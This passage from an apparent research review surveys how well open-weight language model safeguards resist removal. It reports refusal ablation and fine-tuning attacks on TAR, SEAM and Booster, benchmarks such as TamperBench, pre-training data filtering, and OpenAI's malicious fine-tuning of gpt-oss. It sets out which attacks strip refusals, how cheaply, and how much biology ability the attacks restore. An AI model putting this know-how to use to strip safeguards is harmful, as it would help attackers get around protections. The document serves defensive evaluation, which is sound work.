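| ART alone | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method helps mainly against the attack it was trained against. ART alone does nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR helps more against fine-tuning than against ablation. Combining them gives some protection against both, but ablation still succeeds two times in three. Wang and colleagues found that replies from a ruined model could score as harmful and still contain nothing useful, so the 73.4% for SEAM after fine-tuning doesn't by itself refute them. Kuo and colleagues trained these safeguards themselves, so the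 original versions might have done somewhat better.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures in other small models, including a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and a model whose safety training began during pre-training. Combining hostile system prompts with pre-filled replies substantially increased harmful replies, as did refusal ablation on its own. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before release, because an attacker will probably try the easiest method first.

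### How much a higher cost is worth

Defenders of these methods can fairly say that they never promised an unbreakable model. Rosati and colleagues define success as making an attack require more resources than the attacker has. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, and say that their safeguard "can eventually be circumvented". Qi and colleagues agree that making attacks require more resources can be worthwhile and that a partial defence is still progress. But the original TAR paper made stronger claims in its abstract than in its list of limitations, and people deciding whether to release a model may read only the abstract.

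Even a weak safeguard stops some people. Someone who tries one standard attack, gets a broken model and gives up has caused no harm. Qi and colleagues had to do some investigation to find the attacks that defeated TAR, and the average attacker may not bother to do the same.

This argument is weaker for open weights than for most kinds of security, because only one person has to succeed. Once that person shares the modified model, others can use it without repeating the work. The thousands of modified models already online show how easily this happens. Making safeguards harder to remove would protect the public mainly if it deterred the most capable and persistent attackers, and present methods are far from doing that. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest a natural upper limit on how hard removal needs to be, since an attacker with a large fraction of the original training budget could train an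 unrestricted model instead. TAR's resistance becomes unreliable somewhere between 500 and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, which is a tiny amount of computing by comparison.

The methods may be more useful against accidental loss of refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records usually wants to keep the model's refusals and won't search for ways to remove them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model and an undefended one on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests. In a separate test afterwards, the SEAM model refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the undefended model. RepNoise kept its protection through training on some harmless tasks but lost much of it after training on the 100 harmless examples that Qi and colleagues used, so a company would need to repeat the safety tests after its own training.

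## How to measure tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues overturned several published results by changing details that the original testers had held fixed, such as the order of the training examples. Two teams can test the same safeguard and reach opposite conclusions if they use different attacks. Casper and colleagues found in their 2026 survey of open problems that the field still had no standard procedure for testing tamper resistance.

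### What to settle before the test

Let w₀ be the released weights and w the weights after an attack. Let H(w) be a score for harmfulness and U(w) a score for general ability. The tester tries many attacks and looks for

the largest H(w), subject to cost(w) ≤ b and U(w) ≥ (1 − ε) × U(w₀)

Here b is the attacker's budget, and ε is the share of general ability the attacker may give up. The tester must also decide which kinds of change to allow, how many settings to try for each, and how to measure H. It's best to make these choices before seeing any results, because a developer who makes them afterwards can pick a budget at which the safeguard still works.

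How well a safeguard resists tampering depends heavily on which weights the attacker trains and on what data. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), most existing safeguards target low-rank fine-tuning and do poorly when the attacker trains every weight. The paper proposes a safeguard called PATCHER and tests it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After fine-tuning on one collection of harmful examples, the PATCHER model fulfilled 18% of the requests in a standard set, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on a different collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. A tester who used only the first collection would have greatly overestimated the protection.

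An attacker can also switch to reinforcement learning, rewarding harmful replies that the model writes itself instead of supplying examples to imitate. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that RepNoise, SEAM and two other safeguards lost all their protection within 50 steps of such training. The paper proposes a rival safeguard, and the older ones were built for attackers who supply examples, but someone with the weights can use either method.

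### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, makes all five choices explicit. Its main experiment covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added safeguards, including TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training.

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Six of these use harmful examples, and two use harmless text to imitate a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals. The ninth attack disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. The nine attacks do not include refusal ablation, which is a significant gap.

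For each model and each fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Each trial ran for at most 1,024 steps. The ninth attack needed seven or eight times the computing resources per run, so the researchers used a single published configuration for it. They measured every attacked model with StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro, discarded any that lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, and reported the highest remaining StrongREJECT score. The 10% is relative, so a model that started at 45% had to stay at or above 40.5%.

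All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added safeguard, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. The attack that most often scored highest combined harmful examples with jailbreak-style prompts. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for low-rank fine-tuning, so an attacker would have lost little by using the simplest method.

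TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Some of this gap comes from formatting, because the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. A more flexible grader raised its score to 0.24, which is still very low.

The 10% limit doesn't reflect this damage because it is set relative to each model's own score before the attack. An attacked TAR model needed a score of only about 0.16 to qualify. Testers therefore have to report separately how much ability a model loses from the safeguard itself, before any attack.

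Hossain and colleagues also installed seven safeguards themselves on three base models. With four of them, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing, and still allowed average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

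### Why the attacked model has to work

A search program that maximises only the harmfulness score may choose a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its ability. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on ability loss, the version of Qwen3 8B that scored as most harmful under full fine-tuning got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack. That is not far above guessing, so the model would be of little practical help despite its high StrongREJECT score.

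The 10% limit is a judgement call. Raising it to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. An attacker who needs help with one narrow task might accept an even larger loss of general capability. Testers can address this by reporting results at several limits, as Hossain and colleagues do in an appendix.

A tight limit also requires precise measurement. The researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing. For a model with a true accuracy of 45%, the limit is 4.5 percentage points, and the standard error with 560 questions is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 560), or about 2.1 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error in the difference, but some trials near the limit probably passed or failed by chance.

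MMLU-Pro was a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. The measures of harm agreed less well. Changes in StrongREJECT scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in scores on three other safety tests.

The two standard StrongREJECT graders gave different average scores for the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct after malicious attacks. The average was 0.85 with a general-purpose language model as the grader and 0.76 with a smaller model trained for grading. A threshold such as "below 0.5" therefore means little unless the tester names the grader.

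A low score after tampering may also reflect a weak model. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two models refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

### Safeguards against a weaker attacker

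Some of the safeguards that failed were designed for a less determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues tested two of them more fairly with a weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They first found the strongest version of this attack against an undefended model, then tuned the safeguards' settings against it, and then searched the attack's settings again. That order is realistic because an attacker can study the finished model before choosing what to do.

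Booster, one of the two safeguards, trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning makes less progress. With tuned settings, it lowered the StrongREJECT score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. The other safeguard, a simplified version of TAR, lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. After the full-strength attack, models trained with any version of either safeguard still scored at least 0.82.

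Booster could help a company whose training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but it offers almost no protection against someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals. The safeguard and the models are the same in both cases, and only the attacker's budget and data differ.

### The tamper resistance integral

TamperBench reports the worst model that each attack produced, which hides how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results into one number. At step t they calculate

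TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this curve over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, which implies that the researchers rescaled time so that the whole attack has length 1.

Suppose two models both start with a TRS of 0.4 and end with 0.2. The first drops after 400 of the 500 steps and the second after 50. Their integrals are 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, although the final models score the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two scores instead of averaging them so that a safe but useless model gets little credit. They multiply at each step, before summing, because a model could otherwise score well by being safe at some steps and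 capable at others.

The integral is less suitable for estimating the worst case, because an attacker who can run 500 steps gets the same result from both models in the example. The product can also give very different models the same score. A model that guesses every answer would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, for a TRS of 0.19. A capable model that gets 70% on WMDP-Bio and 65% on the general tests would have about the same TRS.

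Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added protection against tampering, came first, and TAR came last. TAR's average safety of 0.917 corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, slightly ahead of the undefended Llama 3.1 at 0.316. But halving the number of examples per step changed the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. The researchers ran each attack at fixed settings, without searching widely over alternatives, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would hold out longest against a determined attacker.

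### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Researchers can publish the whole curve of harmfulness against training steps instead of reducing it to one number. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Few Steps Further* for six safeguards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points over 3,375 steps. This follows 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues on testing machine-learning defences, which was to plot an attack's success against its length and check that doubling the length doesn't make it more successful.

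In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than when it was released. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.37 on average, with a range of 0.02 to 0.52. The safeguards made practically no difference on Llama 3.1 8B at the highest training speed: after three passes through the harmful examples, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

One combination did hold, with a safeguard called VAA keeping the harmfulness score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. On Qwen3 8B, VAA's harmfulness score peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24 as the model lost general ability. An attacker could have kept the copy from the peak, so a tester who checked only the final score would have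 underestimated the danger.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and used one set of 9,000 examples, so they can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr for longer or against other data. They conclude that resistance at one budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one.

### Steps, tokens, computing and money

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget in training steps. Each step is one update of the weights, calculated from a batch of examples, and batch size varies a lot between studies. The table uses figures that O'Brien and colleagues collected for their own and earlier tests, plus figures from the study by Zloczower and colleagues.

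| Test | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, so it counts an example each time it is used. It is an upper limit, because a study's longest run may not have used its largest batch, but it shows that a 3,000-step attack can use far fewer examples than a 500-step one. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss can't go in the table, because OpenAI reported extensive fine-tuning but gave no figures for steps, batches or examples. Steps are even harder to compare in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write several replies before each update.

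Counting tokens corrects for batch size and example length. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reverse the usual procedure by fixing the level of ability the attacker wants and counting the tokens needed to reach it. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they found that one safeguard increased the tokens needed for a 1-billion-parameter model about 20-fold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million.

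A large ratio can still mean a small cost. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about half a minute. By the same method, training the 6.9-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues on 300 million tokens would take the chip under nine hours and cost about $26 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

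These rough figures fit a remark by Casper and colleagues that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Using several chips would shorten the time. Attacking a larger model takes more computing, but so does training one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore expresses the attacker's computing as a share of the computing used in the original training, and finds that this share falls as models grow. The share helps show whether an attacker would do better to train a new model from scratch.

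Measuring an attack by one successful run leaves out the failed runs, as well as the skill and data the attacker needed. A full search in TamperBench could take up to 40 × 1,024 steps, or about 41,000, for one attack on one model. In a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best StrongREJECT scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70 at similar levels of general ability. Good data evidently helps, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining it is much of an obstacle.

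Developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best safeguards withstand only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. They add that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency, as TAR did. The 10,000-step attack in the table differs because the team tested its own models and had filtered their training data rather than adding a safeguard after training. At the prices above, several hundred steps on a model of this size would cost an attacker a few dollars at most, so the expense alone would deter almost no one.

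### Wording a bounded claim

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* gives every model the same retraining attack, capped at 500 steps, and claims only to rank the models under that attack. It acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. A stronger attack could also change the ranking, since some safeguards may fail earlier than others.

For the TAR model in TamperBench, the testers could write: "We tried nine attacks on the released weights. For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, we searched 40 combinations of settings, with at most 1,024 steps and 1,350 examples per run. Among the attacked models that kept at least 90% of the released model's MMLU-Pro score, the highest StrongREJECT score with this grader was 0.76. The released model scores 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 without the safeguard. We did not test refusal ablation, longer training or more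 examples."

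## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers apply unlearning and refusal training to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. They can also remove that material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Łucki and colleagues found that after unlearning, a few harmless examples can be enough to restore most of the knowledge. If a model never had the knowledge, such examples have nothing to restore, and removing the model's refusals only makes it willing to give wrong answers. The attacker has to find text that contains the missing facts and train the model on enough of it. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences now available.

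### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pre-training collection, go straight into the training data. In the second, a small classifier processes the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The keyword search takes little computing and leaves the classifier far fewer documents to process, so the classifier used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

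The researchers' strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged. Their weak filter did the same for most of the training, and used the classifier only in a short final phase on more carefully chosen text. In that phase, the weak filter removed about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter. Both filters discarded a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

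Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained twice on a small part of their text to reach that total, so differences between the models should reflect the content of the text rather than its amount.

The unfiltered model reached about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, which hides the alternatives and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, though applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training lowered its scores more than filtering did. Filtering caused no visible loss on the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from hazardous biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have had effects that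 these benchmarks don't measure.

### Ten thousand steps, and what they cost

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the hazardous biology left out of their training data. They ran two full and two low-rank fine-tuning attacks, each using 305 million tokens of text on the subject over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted these attacks for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on general encyclopaedia articles did not change their hazardous knowledge, as expected if they had no suppressed knowledge to restore.

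O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by adding to the training data biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. They hoped that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. The attempt failed, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess answers.

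Ten thousand steps is a long attack by this field's standards, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of one such run at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They also treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to undo the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as an attack that the models withstood.

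The better argument for filtering is that an attacker needs the right text to train the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, which should be harder to assemble. But that sum covered test questions as well as training text, and the researchers say nobody understands well how good an attacker's data would have to be.

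Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get because most of it is public. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and developers typically release their weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

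When the researchers withheld data on only some families of viruses, the models learned little about those families but learned about the others normally. Restricting access to a small amount of the most sensitive data might therefore protect a filtered model better than more filtering would.

### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could supply the same kind of information, and many AI systems now include one.

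Circuit breaking, by contrast, made models bad at using hazardous biology even when the prompt contained the answer, but fine-tuning undid this. A filtered model with circuit breaking added also did badly on questions that came with the abstract, but it withstood fine-tuning only slightly better, if at all, than a model with filtering alone. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

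O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who has found the right paper hardly needs a model to read it to them. That is a fair point about their own test, in which each answer appeared in a single abstract. It is less convincing for a project that involves combining dozens of papers and working out what went wrong in an experiment. A capable model might help a good deal there even if it had learned none of the facts in training, and the test doesn't measure that kind of help.

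### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. The researchers trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't lower its score, and expected it to beat gpt-oss on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

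Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety. They add that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on the biology text left out of its training data. That is probably true, but it isn't reassuring if the reason is that gpt-oss already has the abilities that text would teach.

The results most likely differ because the filters differed in strength. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their topic, whereas OpenAI kept half of the datasets it filtered. Facts tend to appear in many documents, so a model can lose half of the documents and still learn most of the facts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 800-million-parameter models in which the filter recognised only half of the specialist text and let the rest through. The filtered models predicted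 specialist text as well as an unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training, so removing half the text had set them back by only about 15% of a training run.

The tests also differed, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for facts, while OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. That task probably depends more on reasoning and on ordinary biology that no filter would remove. The larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters and extensive training in reasoning, is also much better able to work out an answer it never read than a 6.9-billion-parameter model that has not learned to follow instructions.

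Finally, OpenAI's comparison was not a controlled experiment. The models in *Deep Ignorance* differ mainly in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways that affect their biology scores. Casper and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to say why one filter worked and another didn't. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that a mild filter can achieve very little, but much weaker evidence about what a strict filter would do in a model of that size.

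### Whether filtering still works in larger models

So far researchers have found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The reverse would be expected if larger models were better at filling gaps in their knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trains models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It filters single tokens as well as whole documents. Token filtering can remove one medical sentence from a news story and keep the rest. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model never learns to predict the original token.

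At 1.8 billion parameters, the study's model with the strictest token filtering was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. An attacker also needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU, and 13 times as many after the strictest token filtering.

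Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on specialist text mainly by learning how language works, which they can learn from any text. Larger models go on to learn specialist facts, which they can't do if the specialist text has been filtered out of their training data.

The largest of these models is still far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. According to the token-filtering study, the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few in the prompt. The study also found that even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective.

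### Facts, habits and shared skills

Filtering seems to work best for specialist science. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Some of the filtered models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist the fine-tuning for longer than the unfiltered ones.

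Their explanation is that a model can be abusive, or agree to a harmful request, without any precise knowledge, because it can learn insults and obedience from almost any large collection of text. A technical fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has read none of them will struggle to guess it. Seeing some toxic text may even help a model recognise and avoid it. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern, in which filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The domain may need to be quite broad, since Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering a niche scientific topic did not give lasting protection.

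Hacking is a harder case because a programmer who can find flaws to fix can usually find flaws to exploit, and much the same text teaches both. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. A filter strict enough to keep a model from attacking computers might also make it useless for defending them.

A developer can train a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject even though it knows little about that subject, but how well this works depends on the kind of filter. The token-filtering study tested this by training its 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the strictest token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

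### Knowledge in removable parts

A developer who filters the training data must choose between a model that knows a subject and one that doesn't, or pay to train both. Several groups have tried to train one model with its dangerous knowledge in a separate part. The developer can then delete that part before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of each layer's weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as about that subject, only the reserved weights change. For some of the other text, they switch off the reserved weights so the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

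The method's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes them too. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from under one million tokens. In a test on Wikipedia text with biology as the unwanted subject, a 254-million-parameter model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, the same as with a strict filter, whereas it needed only 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

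Roland and colleagues add a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, so that one training run can yield models with different combinations of knowledge. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and considerably better when half were missing. In the latter case, the model with deleted modules kept as much specialist performance as an unfiltered model reaches after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Their retraining attack used about half a million tokens per subject, about 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so it shows little about how well the method would resist a persistent attacker. They also expect that no method will cleanly separate skills that overlap heavily.

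Both methods have to start before pre-training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move hazardous knowledge out of models that have already been trained, with up to about 35 billion parameters. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text, and then deletes the new ones. A round of RMU unlearning then suppresses the hazardous knowledge that remains.

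In the headline test, WMDP-Bio accuracy in the Qwen3.5 model rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. But the extra experts were still in place during that fine-tuning and could absorb hazardous knowledge, and the researchers deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the relevant case for open weights is fine-tuning after the deletion, which Jin and colleagues also report. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent.

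| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Experts deleted, then RMU | The same, after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 |

In the first two models, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the RMU step. The deletion seems to have lasted, but it had removed only about 20 points. Most of the original drop came from unlearning, and that part disappeared, as it had in other unlearned models. The fine-tuning text contained no life science, so a deliberate attack with hazardous text would probably recover more.

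## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

Even after filtering the training data and teaching a model to refuse, a developer needs to know what an attacker could get out of it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They then compared the resulting model with other models and with human experts.

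The developers of earlier open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. gpt-oss-120b did well by that standard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it gave safe replies to 98% to 99% of jailbreak prompts, about the same as the closed model o4-mini. But one extra stage of training cut its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

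### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist training data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The longest attacks in academic studies of tamper resistance cost around $50, so this attacker has at least 20,000 times as much to spend. The seven-figure budget is an assumption, and OpenAI left estimating the actual cost of such an attack for later.

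OpenAI also assumes that the attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The cost of computing alone might not prevent this. OpenAI reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. The assumption therefore depends mostly on the attacker lacking the expertise, the data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

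To remove refusals, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. To raise its abilities, they trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a computer terminal. They used the training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They left out a third category of risk, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

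OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold and treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as above it. The researchers therefore used o3 as their main baseline.

### From zero to above the experts

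The clearest result comes from long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and had a language model grade the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts scored about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than the experts.

The score of zero accurately reflected how the released model behaved, but it was useless for judging what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and less to the specialist training. Other researchers have removed refusals from large models with a few dozen examples, so an attacker with far less than the seven-figure budget could probably have gotten much of the same ability.

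A model that beats the experts on this test isn't necessarily more useful than they are in a laboratory. The rival open-weight models scored about as well as the retrained gpt-oss once the researchers had worked around those models' refusals. The retrained gpt-oss did less well on the other biology tests, which were harder.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
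|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Lower |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% or 80% | Between the two | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Lower |

OpenAI calculated the expert baseline for the second test in two ways. An expert who did better than 80% of the others scored 63%, while taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave a score of 80%. In the model card, o3 also comes out ahead on this test, but only by one point, which is too small a difference to matter.

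In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding errors in protocols, so the researchers added training data for that task. The model still fell short of the experts. Taking a majority vote over many answers, a common way to improve results, did not raise its score on the multiple-choice test of practical know-how.

### Why retraining did little for cybersecurity

The released gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity test, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. They tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden string, and on five simulated networks that require a series of steps. After training on easier puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. Without hints, every model,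 including o3, scored 0% on the simulated networks.

The web browser that had helped in biology made little difference. The retrained model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early. The model already had a lot of training in working independently, so it isn't surprising that a little more didn't change much.

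In cybersecurity, where the model did not refuse, an ordinary test of the released weights had already shown fairly well what it could do.

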